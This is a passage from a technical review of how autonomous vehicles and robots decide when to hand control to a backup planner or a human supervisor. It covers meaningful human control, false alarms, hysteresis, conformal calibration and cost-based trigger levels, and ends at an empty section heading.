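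After the trigger, the planner temporarily lowers the penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit, and it finds a path around the cyclist through the oncoming lane. The cyclist's score drops as the car passes, and the policymaker's drops while the car is over the line. The driver's, cyclist's and policymaker's scores all return to 1 once the car is back in its lane and clear of the bicycle. The car reaches the goal after 18 seconds. Without the supervision layer, it stays behind the cyclist the whole way, takes 35 seconds, and ends with a driver's score near zero.

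### Meaningful human control without a person in the loop

No person takes part in the decision to overtake. Before the drive, the researchers encoded the human reasons and decided what a trigger would do. The driver's low score triggers a new plan, but the car crosses the line because the researchers let the planner give the law less weight after a trigger.

The framework is based on meaningful human control, an idea that came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics feared that such weapons could kill civilians when nobody could be held responsible (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*). In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a philosophical theory with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to human reasons.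 The second, tracing, requires that responsibility for the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person. Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls, so a car can in principle satisfy both without anyone watching it.

The Delft framework addresses only tracking, so if the car hit someone in the oncoming lane, the scores would show why it had looked for a new path but not who should be held responsible for the crash. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* notes that responsibility for an automated car may be spread among the government, regulators, the manufacturer and the driver.

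Tracking also depends on whose reasons the designers include and how they measure them. Suryana and colleagues in the Delft group interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, about what automated vehicles should consider. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, fairness and comfort. Several experts treated obeying traffic rules as a strict moral minimum, while one regarded the rules as guidelines that a car could override for safety or fairness. All 18 were interviewed as specialists in automated driving, so the study doesn't show what ordinary cyclists or passengers would say.

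The researchers also set the time limits, based on studies of cyclists and drivers, but those studies allow different values. For the same overtaking case, *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 seconds for the cyclist and 15 for the driver, instead of 5 and 10. With a 15-second limit, the driver's score would not reach 0.7 until 16.8 seconds.

*CARE-Drive* also tested giving reasons to a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, as text. Without the reasons, the model chose to stay behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. With the reasons and an instruction to think step by step, it chose to overtake in all 30, as most of the experts recommended. But when an oncoming car was present and the prompt said that the passenger was in a hurry, the model became less likely to overtake. Written reasons can therefore change a decision in a way that the people who wrote them did not expect.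 The model took between 4 and 20 seconds on average to answer, depending on the length of its explanation.

### When no plan satisfies everyone

The framework's formal statement requires every stakeholder's score to stay at or above the trigger level throughout the drive. No overtaking path on a narrow road can do this, because the cyclist's score falls below the trigger level of 0.7 whenever the car is less than 6.2 metres away. A pass at 1.5 metres gives the cyclist a score of 0.27. On the 7-metre-wide road in the follow-up paper, even a car driving along the far edge would be about 5.5 metres from the cyclist, whose score would be 0.61.

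Taken literally, the trigger rule would therefore require another plan mid-pass, while the car was in the oncoming lane. Suryana and colleagues treat the drop as temporary and do not specify what the car should do if every new plan also scores too low. They leave the choice between conflicting reasons to future work.

One plan, following the bicycle at 13 metres for the rest of the trip, does satisfy all three formulas. The driver's score falls only when the car is within 12 metres of the bicycle, so it would stay at 1 even if the car crawled along for an hour. The score is supposed to represent the wish to arrive, but it measures time spent close behind a bicycle. A planner that searched for the highest scores could exploit this difference.

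The policymaker's formula is lenient too. On lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores 0.705, just enough to avoid a trigger.

The follow-up paper tries to settle the choice by ranking four plans after the trigger: passing with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. It gives each plan $T$ the score

$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_i w_i F_i(T),$$

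where $F_i$ is stakeholder $i$'s average score over the whole plan, $w_i$ is that stakeholder's weight, and $B$ is a "balance function" that falls to zero if any stakeholder has no weight. With equal weights, the closest pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

This result is awkward for a method meant to protect the cyclist, and the formulas may explain it. With an 8-metre limit, the cyclist's distance score is 0.25 for a pass at 1 metre and 0.30 for a pass at 2 metres, so the extra metre adds only 0.05. It also takes the car further over the line, which can lower the policymaker's score by up to 0.18. Averaging over time then reduces the effect of a brief moment of danger.

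The balance function depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number and can't change their order. Suryana and colleagues found that small changes in the weights could abruptly change which plan ranked first, but they don't say which weights are right.

The evidence for the original framework is one simulated case, driven once with the supervision layer and once without. It shows that a falling score can make a planner replan and that the new plan can save time, but not how often the layer would trigger at a bad moment, such as when a hill hides an oncoming lorry. The researchers acknowledge that a threshold cannot capture how human drivers make such judgements.

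### Switching to a different planner

A neural planner that has rarely encountered an ambulance running a red light may drive into the junction as one crosses, and running the same network again could produce the same plan. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) instead has the vehicle switch to a different kind of planner when a plan scores too low. The idea comes from dual process theory in psychology, which describes human thought as a mix of fast intuition and slower reasoning.

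A neural network called TransFuser++ does the routine driving. A separate program checks each path against a risk field, which is a map that gives every point around the car a risk value. Each vehicle or pedestrian adds a bell-shaped hill of risk:

$$\text{risk}(x,y) = A\,\exp\!\left[-\tfrac12\left(\frac{\Delta x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{\Delta y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right].$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances from the object's centre along its length and width, $A$ is the height of the hill, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set its spread. Lane markings, forbidden lanes, junctions and the area off the road also add risk. For each moment of the plan, the program predicts where the car and the other road users will be and adds up the risk at the car's position. If the highest total exceeds 0.7, a model predictive planner takes over and looks for the path with the least risk. The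 Delft framework also uses a trigger level of 0.7, but the score here measures risk and can go well above 1.

Written traffic rules shape the field. For example, the car loses its right of way if an emergency vehicle is within 20 metres of the next junction or will reach it within 10 seconds. The junction then becomes a high-risk area, and any plan to enter it triggers a switch. A purely physical score, such as time to collision, does not account for such rules.

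The researchers tested the design in the CARLA simulator with a car or an ambulance running a red light. They combined two vehicle types with five speeds, four starting distances and four junctions, which made 160 scenarios. TransFuser++ alone hit the other vehicle in 48 of them, and the combined system hit it in 5.

But the combined system also hit a tree or fence in 7 scenarios, which TransFuser++ alone never did. In these cases the second planner steered away from the other vehicle but planned a sharper turn than the car could make. A newer network without a second planner, TransFuser v6, had 8 collisions with the other vehicle and none with the roadside. Counting both kinds of collision, the newer network did slightly better than the combined system.

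The simulation also made the task easier than it would be on the road. The checking program received some perfect information, including other vehicles' true speeds and which of them were emergency vehicles, and the whole system ran slower than real time. Every scenario contained a real danger, so the tests don't provide a false-alarm rate. The formula suggests that it could be high. For an ordinary car 4.5 metres long, with $A = 3$ and $\sigma_x = 6.85$ metres, the risk exceeds 0.7 anywhere within 11.7 metres of the car's centre, measured along its length. Waiting behind that car in a queue would therefore trigger a switch.

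The roadside collisions show why a backup planner needs a trigger that leaves it enough room. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) bases the trigger for a small mobile robot on the set of positions and headings from which a backup controller is certain to recover. The main controller may drive only while the robot stays inside that set. If the calculated set is smaller than the real one, the robot switches to the backup earlier than necessary, so the researchers put much of their work into making the set as large as they can prove. The check takes 0.028 milliseconds on average.

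### Execute, correct or take over: AURA

A person can also correct a machine without driving it. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a delivery robot that travels on pavements. The operator can type a short instruction, draw a path on the camera image, or add an arrow for direction and speed. The robot's own software then steers.

The researchers also describe a judgment module that checks each planned movement before the robot carries it out. The robot then executes the movement, receives a corrective instruction, or, if the movement would break a critical safety condition, needs a human to take over fully.

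One of the module's checks looks for collisions. Software draws the robot's future path on the camera image at the robot's full width, and a second program marks everything impassable, such as walls and obstacles. If $P$ is the set of pixels in the path and $B$ the set of impassable pixels, the module calls for a person when

$$\frac{|P \cap B|}{|P|} > 0.10.$$

If the path covers 20,000 pixels and a wall covers 2,500 of them, the overlap is 12.5%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the module raises a flag. A thin post that covers 1,000 pixels gives only 5%, so the module raises no flag even though the robot would hit the post. The module can also miss distant obstacles, because the far end of the path takes up fewer pixels than the near end. The threshold does keep small errors in the image from raising a flag.

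The other check covers intention. A vision-language model compares the planned path with the path a human operator took and outputs yes or no on whether a person should step in.

Ma and colleagues ran the module on recorded video from 29 scenarios and gave the robot's software deliberately inaccurate target points. They assumed each takeover lasted two seconds. A person would have been in control 41.6% of the time with MBRA, a competing navigation model, and 22.4% with AURA when it received only target points. AURA's figure fell to 12.5% with typed instructions, 9.1% with arrows and 7.7% with drawn paths.

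Whether typed instructions help depends on how long a takeover is assumed to last. When the researchers counted only the moments at which the module called for a person, the share rose from 6.0% without instructions to 7.2% with typed ones, while drawn paths and arrows still reduced it, to 4.5% and 5.0%. The test also had an advantage over a live trip, because the recordings already contained the operator's path for the module to compare with.

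In a real-world trial over 16 routes totalling 2.8 kilometres, people watched the robot and stepped in when necessary. They were in control 1.7% of the time with AURA and between 9.7% and 16.9% with three other systems. The paper also lists 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres for AURA, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.7%, because at walking pace each intervention would have lasted about a tenth of a second. The trial supports correcting the robot by instruction, but it didn't test whether the 10% rule triggers requests for help at the right moments.

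### Preventing rapid switching

A system with one trigger level can switch back and forth repeatedly when the score hovers near that level, which engineers call chattering. Jäger and colleagues list its effects as jerky control, worse performance and extra wear on the machinery. In a car, switching between two planners might also interrupt each one's manoeuvres before they are finished.

The usual remedy for rapid switching between planners is hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for entering and leaving backup mode. For example, a system might switch to its backup planner when a quality score falls below 0.70 and return to the main planner only when the score rises above 0.80. Between the two thresholds, it keeps using the current planner.

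| Score at successive moments | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One level, 0.70** | main | backup | main | backup | main | main | main |
| **Enter below 0.70, leave above 0.80** | main | backup | backup | backup | backup | backup | main |

The single level causes four switches and the separate levels cause two. For a risk score the order is reversed, so the level for leaving the backup mode is lower than the level for entering it. A wider gap between the levels prevents more switching but keeps the car in the backup mode for longer.

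Separate levels don't help if the score jumps past both, as the Delft driver's score can. After 13 seconds of close following, it is 0.55 when the bicycle is 11.9 metres away and 1 when it is 12.1. The stop-and-go driving in the simulation could repeatedly move the car between these distances.

A time rule works better for deciding when to return to the main planner. The system in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) returns to its main controller only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds. In *Causal Scene Narration*, the backup planner keeps control for a minimum number of time steps. The delay should apply only to the return, because a car that has just switched back may need the backup again immediately.

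The vehicle can also smooth the score. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes a robot that passes control between a person and its own software when its performance drops. The robot uses a running average that gives recent errors more weight, so a brief error doesn't cause a switch. Smoothing also makes the robot slower to react to a large, sudden error.

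Chattering can also happen inside a single planner. If the planner rates the paths to the left and right of an obstacle almost equally, a tiny change in the ratings can reverse its choice each time it replans, and the vehicle keeps changing direction in front of the obstacle. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) proposes changing direction only if the new one is better by a set margin.

Some designs avoid hard switches by blending the two controllers' commands, as RAIL does with its safer action. Blending makes the change smoother, but averaging two good commands can produce a bad one. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the blended command can send the vehicle straight into it.

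## How should the trigger level be chosen?

Unsafe plans are rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 is unsafe, and a detector catches 99% of the unsafe plans and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In a million plans, 100 are unsafe and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe plans, so 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 in 100, are real.

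A car that checks its plan ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so this detector would raise about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Another program could respond to all of them, but a driver would soon ignore them or switch the system off. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,000 safe plans, a hundredth of its current rate.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how much driving counts as one check. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), one alarm setting gave false alarms in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of the longer windows containing them, and neither figure is a rate per hour of driving. *BATON* (2026) sets its trigger levels by allowing a fixed number of false alarms per driving hour, which is closer to what a driver would notice.

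### Hits against false alarms

A system that always warns has no misses but raises a false alarm on every safe plan, while a system that never warns has the opposite problem. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) explains that the best possible compromise depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe situations overlap. More calibration data helps engineers set the trigger level, but it doesn't reduce the overlap.

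Suppose the risk scores of safe plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and those of unsafe plans follow one with an average of 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Trigger level | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans flagged | False alarms per hour at ten checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 99% | 25% | 9,000 |
| 2.33 | 75% | 1% | 360 |
| 3.72 | 24% | 0.01% | 3.6 |

Plotting the second column against the third for every possible level gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. No level on this curve catches 99% of unsafe plans with 1% false alarms, because the average scores of safe and unsafe plans would have to be 4.65 standard deviations apart. The AUROC figures for Redoubt are areas under such curves. When unsafe plans are rare, only the left edge of the curve is usable, where few safe plans raise an alarm. Two scores with the same AUROC can catch very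 different shares of unsafe plans in that region.

### Requiring an alarm to persist

A vehicle can cut false alarms simply by acting only when the score stays past the trigger level for several checks in a row. If errors at successive checks were independent, requiring three checks would reduce a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million. The car in the first example would then have one false alarm about every 28 hours, and its hit rate would fall only from 99% to 97%.

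Successive checks are not independent, however. A reflection that looks like an obstacle is usually still there a tenth of a second later, so the real gain is smaller. Waiting for two more checks at ten per second also adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that checks a trained planner's plans and looks for alternatives, and compares it with a simpler monitor. The monitor's score combines the entropy of the planner's candidate scores with the margin between the top two. The monitor intervenes when its score stays above about 0.923 for three consecutive updates and stops after five updates with low scores. In one simulated scene with a pedestrian in the lane, the score didn't stay high for three updates, so the monitor didn't intervene, and the car hit the pedestrian. The paper describes the score as a heuristic,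 not a calibrated probability of failure.

A much longer delay contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's engineers had added "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, this feature held back planned braking for one second while the system alerted the safety driver. Braking during that second could have softened the impact. The driver began braking only after the collision.

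Engineers can limit this danger by requiring a score to persist only if it is slightly past the trigger level, and letting an extreme score trigger braking at once. The vehicle can also respond in a way that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as easing off the accelerator, while it waits for the next check.

### When is asking worth the cost?

A trigger level is also a decision about costs. Let $p$ be the chance that a plan is unsafe, and measure every loss in accidents. If nobody checks the plan, the expected loss is $p$. Asking a supervisor costs $c$, the cost of one request divided by the cost of an accident. The supervisor corrects an unsafe plan with probability $r$ and turns a safe plan into an accident with probability $e$. The expected loss with a check is therefore

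$$c + p(1-r) + (1-p)\,e.$$

Asking pays when this is less than $p$. Moving the terms with $p$ to one side gives $c + e < p(r+e)$, so the trigger level is

$$p > \frac{c+e}{r+e}.$$

Suppose a request is a thousandth as bad as an accident and the supervisor corrects 90% of unsafe plans. If the supervisor never makes a safe plan unsafe, the trigger level is $0.001/0.9$, or about 0.0011. If the supervisor makes 1 in 100 safe plans unsafe, the level is $0.011/0.91$, or about 0.012, which is about eleven times as high.

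In the first example, 0.98% of the alarms are real, which falls between these levels. The alarms are worth answering if the supervisor never spoils a safe plan, but not if it spoils 1 in 100 safe plans. In every 100 alarms, a supervisor with that error rate would prevent 0.9 accidents and cause 0.99. Such a small error rate matters this much because nearly all the plans that reach the supervisor are safe.

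The rule can also determine which supervisor the car should ask. Suppose the driver is the supervisor who spoils 1 safe plan in 100, and the car also has a checking program that corrects half of unsafe plans and spoils 1 safe plan in 2,000. The loss from asking the program ($c = 0.0001$) is a tenth of that from asking the driver. The program is then worth asking when $p$ exceeds 0.0012, but the driver gives a lower expected loss than the program only when $p$ exceeds 0.025. Without the program, the car should ask the driver when $p$ exceeds 0.012, so adding the program roughly doubles the risk at which the car should disturb the driver.

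The rule assumes, among other things, that every unsafe plan causes an accident unless the supervisor corrects it. In real traffic, however, other drivers brake and the planner's next plan may be better. If only a share $a$ of uncorrected unsafe plans would end in an accident, the trigger level becomes $(c+e)/(ar+e)$. With $a = 0.01$ and no spoiled plans, the level rises from 0.0011 to 0.11.

The rule also needs a calibrated $p$. If the software rates plans at 0.001 when 1% of them are unsafe, a trigger level of 0.0011 lets them all through.

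The costs and success rates also have to stay constant, which is unlikely with a human supervisor. A driver may barely mind the first request of the day, but the three-hundredth in an hour takes far more attention, and by then the driver may be dismissing requests without looking. Finally, the rule compares only asking now with never asking. A car that can check again a tenth of a second later can also wait, which is worth doing if the next check will be much more informative and the delay is harmless.

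### Conformal calibration, step by step

When engineers have too few recorded accidents to convert a raw score into a probability, they can use conformal calibration to set the trigger level directly from the raw scores. They choose an acceptable error rate, usually for false alarms, and don't need to know how the scores are distributed.

1. Collect risk scores from acceptable plans, one from each of several separate drives. Nine drives might give 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.37, 0.52 and 0.80.
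2. Choose the highest tolerable false-alarm rate $\delta$, for example 20%.
3. With $n$ scores, calculate $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$.
4. Use the $k$th smallest score as the trigger level. The eighth is 0.52, so the system triggers when a new score is above 0.52.

The nine scores leave ten places where the next score could fall: below the lowest, between two neighbouring scores, or above the highest. If the new drive is like the old ones, all ten places are equally likely. Two of the ten are above 0.52, so an acceptable plan has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm.

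This argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten scores is equally likely. It holds even for random scores, which would also give 20% false alarms but would catch only 20% of the unsafe plans. Conformal calibration therefore controls the false alarm rate, but the share of unsafe plans caught depends on the quality of the score.

The number of example scores limits how low a rate engineers can guarantee. With nine scores, the lowest is 10%, which they get by using the highest score as the trigger level. Guaranteeing a 1% rate requires at least 99 scores.

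### Calibrating for pedestrians: SODA-MPC

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. The system, SODA-MPC, uses an ensemble of ten small networks to predict where the pedestrian will go, and its score is how much the networks disagree. The car plans around the average prediction while the score is below the trigger level. Above that level, it ignores the predictions and avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach moving at up to 4.5 metres per second.

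The researchers took one moment from each of 100 recorded crossings, because several moments from the same crossing would resemble each other and break exchangeability. They set the level at the 97th of the 100 scores, which gives a false-alarm rate of $4/101$, or about 4%.

In ten simulations with normal pedestrians, 12 of 270 checks (4.4%) raised a false alarm. In another ten, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car. The detector flagged 210 of the 230 checks after the change (91.3%). All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the change, so detection took roughly half a second. SODA-MPC avoided every collision. With normal pedestrians, it got past them in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for a version that always relied on the networks.

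The guarantee covers only false alarms. The 91.3% was measured on one kind of strange behaviour, and a pedestrian who did something subtler might not make the networks disagree.

Even the false-alarm rate is an average over all possible sets of 100 crossings, so any one set can give a trigger level that is slightly too high or too low. In theory, the true rate follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain proportions. With these numbers, it would lie between about 1.4% and 7.6% for nine sets in ten. Contreras and colleagues repeated the calibration 3,000 times with artificial pedestrians, and the rates varied as predicted. A larger calibration set narrows the range.

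A low false-alarm rate per check can also become a high rate per encounter. The researchers ran the detector with Trajectron++, a larger prediction network, on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city traffic. They again calibrated for a false-alarm rate of about 4% per check, but counted a pedestrian's whole path as unusual if any single check exceeded the trigger level. The detector then wrongly flagged 869 of 6,230 normal paths, or 13.9%, and caught 91.7% of the altered ones.

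A pedestrian who stays in view for a full 20-second scene gets 41 checks. If false alarms were independent, about 81% of such pedestrians would cause at least one. Many pedestrians are in view for less time, but the gap between 81% and 13.9% also suggests that false alarms cluster on the same people, which is why requiring persistence removes fewer of them than it would if they were independent.

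Engineers who care about the false-alarm rate per trip can calibrate for it directly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on complete, successful robot runs and sets a trigger level that changes during the run. The guarantee then limits the share of successful runs with any false alarm.

### Guaranteeing few misses instead

The same method can limit misses if the calibration examples are unsafe situations. Luo and colleagues did this for a system that warns a driver when another vehicle is about to get too close. Suppose engineers have recorded 19 unsafe situations and set the trigger level at the lowest risk score among them. The next unsafe situation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, and the system misses it only if it ranks lowest, so the miss rate is 5%.

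With fewer than 19 unsafe examples, a system can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% only by warning every time. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30, to leave room for a lower false-alarm rate. To show through conventional testing, with 95% confidence, that a fixed trigger level misses fewer than 5% of unsafe situations, engineers would need at least 59 unsafe examples, and the detector would have to catch every one.

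The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. The 5% is again an average over possible calibration sets, and it applies to each unsafe situation separately, so misses can cluster. This matters little to a driver who has one dangerous encounter in years, but it matters to a company with thousands of cars, because a condition such as low sun could cause many misses on the same evening. In two sets of recorded driving, Luo and colleagues found no strong correlation between misses, and false-alarm rates were below 1% in many of their set-ups.

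*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a warning system for a small drone with 25 unsafe flights, enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most $1/26$, or 3.8%. Adding safe flights to the data reduced false alarms without weakening that guarantee. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a stricter guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the monitor will detect every relevant moment in a run. It does this by calibrating on the hardest moment to detect in each run.

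### When driving conditions change

Exchangeability fails when the new drives differ from the calibration drives. If the nine scores above came from dry days and rain adds 0.3 to each, five of the nine acceptable plans would exceed the level of 0.52, and the false-alarm rate would be above 50% instead of 20%. If a worn sensor instead makes dangerous scenes look ordinary, the scores stay low and the car receives fewer alarms, which is harder to notice than an excess of them.

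According to *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025), real deployments rarely preserve exchangeability, so its planner compares recent scores with the calibration scores before relying on the guarantee. This comparison needs enough recent scores to detect a difference, so it can detect a week of winter driving more easily than a sudden patch of fog.

Another remedy is to recalibrate for conditions that the car can measure. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The vehicle kept a safety zone around each obstacle's predicted position, and conformal calibration sized the zones to contain the obstacles' true paths 90% of the time. The researchers then created ten new environments by changing the obstacles' speeds and destinations.

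A vehicle that planned only once, at the start, often broke the safety limit when it used zones calibrated under the original conditions. Replanning at every step reduced collisions, even when the zones contained the obstacles less often than the intended 90% of the time. The study's proposed method measures how fast the obstacles move sideways, generates artificial calibration data for that speed, and adds a margin for errors in the artificial data. It kept the 90% rate in all ten environments, with almost no safety violations. But the car must measure whatever has changed for the method to work. The researchers also trained the data generator on five of the ten environments, and the other five were similar, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method would handle a completely different kind of change.

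Software can also adjust the level as it drives. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) and *When World Models Lie* (2026) both use the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate that the software currently uses to set the level, and $\lambda$ controls the speed of adjustment. The term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the level and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and $\lambda = 0.01$, each exceedance lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which raises the level. Each check without one raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. The two balance when 1 check in 20 exceeds the level.

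This rule does not require exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run average error rate. A car could have no errors for an hour and then a burst of them in a tunnel. The rule suits prediction errors, because the software can check a moment later where the pedestrian actually went. It suits a danger score less well, because the software gets no feedback on whether an alarm was false. If the software counted every alarm as an error, a long stretch of real danger would raise the trigger level and make the car less sensitive.

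### AutoAgent0's level of 0.43

Instead of calibrating a score against data, engineers can build it from rules and work out which plans each level would reject. AutoAgent0 takes this approach with a version of the PDM score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula from NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates plans on recorded drives:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}.$$

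$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. The other terms are time to collision ($TTC$), progress along the route ($EP$) and comfort ($C$), and a good result in one can make up for a poor one in another. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), progress can take any value from 0 to 1, while time to collision and comfort are either 0 or 1. A safe, comfortable plan with 60% progress scores $(5+3+2)/12 = 0.83$.

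AutoAgent0 replaces comfort with lane keeping ($LK$) and adds another multiplying term:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times TTC_{\text{VRU}} \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,LK}{12}.$$

The new term, $TTC_{\text{VRU}}$, is zero if a pedestrian causes the time-to-collision check to fail. The progress term reaches its maximum at an average speed of 5 metres per second. The lane-keeping term is zero if the plan ends more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the nearest lane. The system rejects any plan that scores below 0.43.

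If two of the three added terms are zero, the score can't exceed $5/12$ (0.417), so the plan always fails. If only time to collision is zero, the score can reach $7/12$ (0.583), and the plan can pass. The system can therefore accept a plan that fails the time-to-collision check because of another vehicle, as long as it doesn't fail the separate collision check.

Whether such a plan passes depends on how far it goes. With full marks for lane keeping, it needs progress of at least 0.632, since $(5 \times 0.632 + 2)/12 = 0.43$. For the four-second plans in the main experiments, that is about 12.6 metres. Because the score adds progress to safety, it can reject a plan that covers 12 metres towards a possible conflict and pass an equally risky one that covers 13.

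The formula also penalises pulling over. A plan that ends on a hard shoulder gets only 0.5 for the drivable area. If the shoulder lies beside a lane 3.5 metres wide, the plan also gets zero for lane keeping, because the shoulder starts 1.75 metres from the lane's centre. Its score is then at most $0.5 \times 10/12$, or 0.417, so the system would reject it however safe the shoulder was. AutoAgent0 can still brake in its lane when no plan passes, because its emergency braking doesn't have to meet the trigger level.

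*AutoAgent0* tests six levels on 34 simulated routes with the complete system. Multiplying the reported rates by 34 gives these counts:

| Trigger level | Routes completed successfully | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Share of checks that rejected the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.40 | 29 | 4 | 2 | 0.7% |
| **0.43** | **30** | **2** | **2** | **1.1%** |
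| 0.45 | 28 | 5 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 0.60 | 26 | 1 | 8 | 4.2% |
| 0.84 | 22 | 0 | 12 | 8.6% |

The broad pattern makes sense, because the time-to-collision check becomes compulsory at 0.60 and a zero in any term leads to rejection at 0.84, so collisions fall and more cars get stuck. The comparison between 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45 is much weaker evidence. Collisions go from four to two to five, but raising the level from 0.43 to 0.45 changes the rules very little, so the difference is most likely due to chance. The paper says only that the results support 0.43 on these routes, not that it is the best level elsewhere.

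The lowest level also rejected a larger share of plans than 0.43 did. The trigger level affects which situations the car gets into later, so engineers can't predict the number of alarms at one level from a recording made at another.

Choosing 0.43 over 0.60 also implies a judgement about how much worse a collision is than a stuck car. On these routes, the higher level had one fewer collision and six more timeouts. If that difference is real, someone who thinks a collision is more than six times as bad as a stuck car should prefer 0.60. If a stuck car is a thousandth as bad as an accident, as in the cost rule's example, the best of the six levels would be 0.84. The benchmark's success rate counts a collision and a timeout as equal failures, so choosing by success rate leads to a much lower level than a road-safety regulator might choose.

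### Fixed and varying levels

A fixed level is easier to test and explain, but the same score can mean different levels of risk in different places. A risk score of 0.5 might precede an accident once in 10,000 times on a motorway and once in 100 times beside a school. Engineers who use the raw score therefore need a separate trigger level for each kind of place. If they have converted the score into a calibrated probability $p$, it already accounts for this difference, and location alone is no reason to change the level.

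Luo and colleagues use Mondrian conformal calibration, which guarantees the error rate separately within each category. Their categories are safe and unsafe situations, but engineers could also divide the data by road type or speed. Each category then needs its own examples. If each needs about 30 unsafe situations, using four road types and three speed ranges raises the total from 30 to 360. The trigger can also fire suddenly when a car crosses from one category to another, even if the traffic has not changed, so the boundaries need the same protection against rapid switching as the trigger level.

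Under the cost rule, higher speed has two opposing effects on the trigger level. An accident at 20 metres per second involves four times the energy of one at 10. If its cost is also four times as high, the relative cost of asking falls from 0.001 to 0.00025, and the trigger level falls from 0.0011 to 0.0003. But a supervisor has less time to act at the higher speed, which lowers $r$ and raises the level. If the supervisor is slow, the solution may be to check further ahead.

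AutoAgent0 keeps its trigger level at 0.43 but checks further ahead for collisions when the car needs longer to stop. It normally checks for collisions with vehicles over the next 1.5 seconds and with pedestrians over the next 3 seconds. If the car's stopping time plus half a second is longer than the normal period, it checks over that time instead. For a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the check for vehicles covers 1.75 seconds at 5 metres per second and 3 seconds at 10 metres per second.

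The trigger level also depends on the supervisor's workload. If a remote employee is free, with $c = 0.001$, $r = 0.9$ and $e = 0$, the level is 0.0011. When many cars are waiting, each request delays the others and the employee has less time to look. If $c$ rises to 0.005 and $r$ falls to 0.5, the level becomes 0.01, about nine times as high. The higher level makes the best use of the employee's time, but it lets riskier plans go ahead unchecked. A storm could overload the staff just as it makes driving more dangerous, so the car needs a response that doesn't depend on a free employee, such as slowing down or ending the trip.

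## How well do triggers foresee a driver's takeover?

A warning helps a driver only if it comes before the driver would have acted anyway. Researchers can test whether warnings would come early enough by using recordings of ordinary driving, which show when drivers took over and what the car's sensors had measured beforehand. In the tests so far, software detected some takeovers that had already begun, but it could predict hardly any takeovers from the road, the car's motion and the driver's posture.

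### Detection and anticipation

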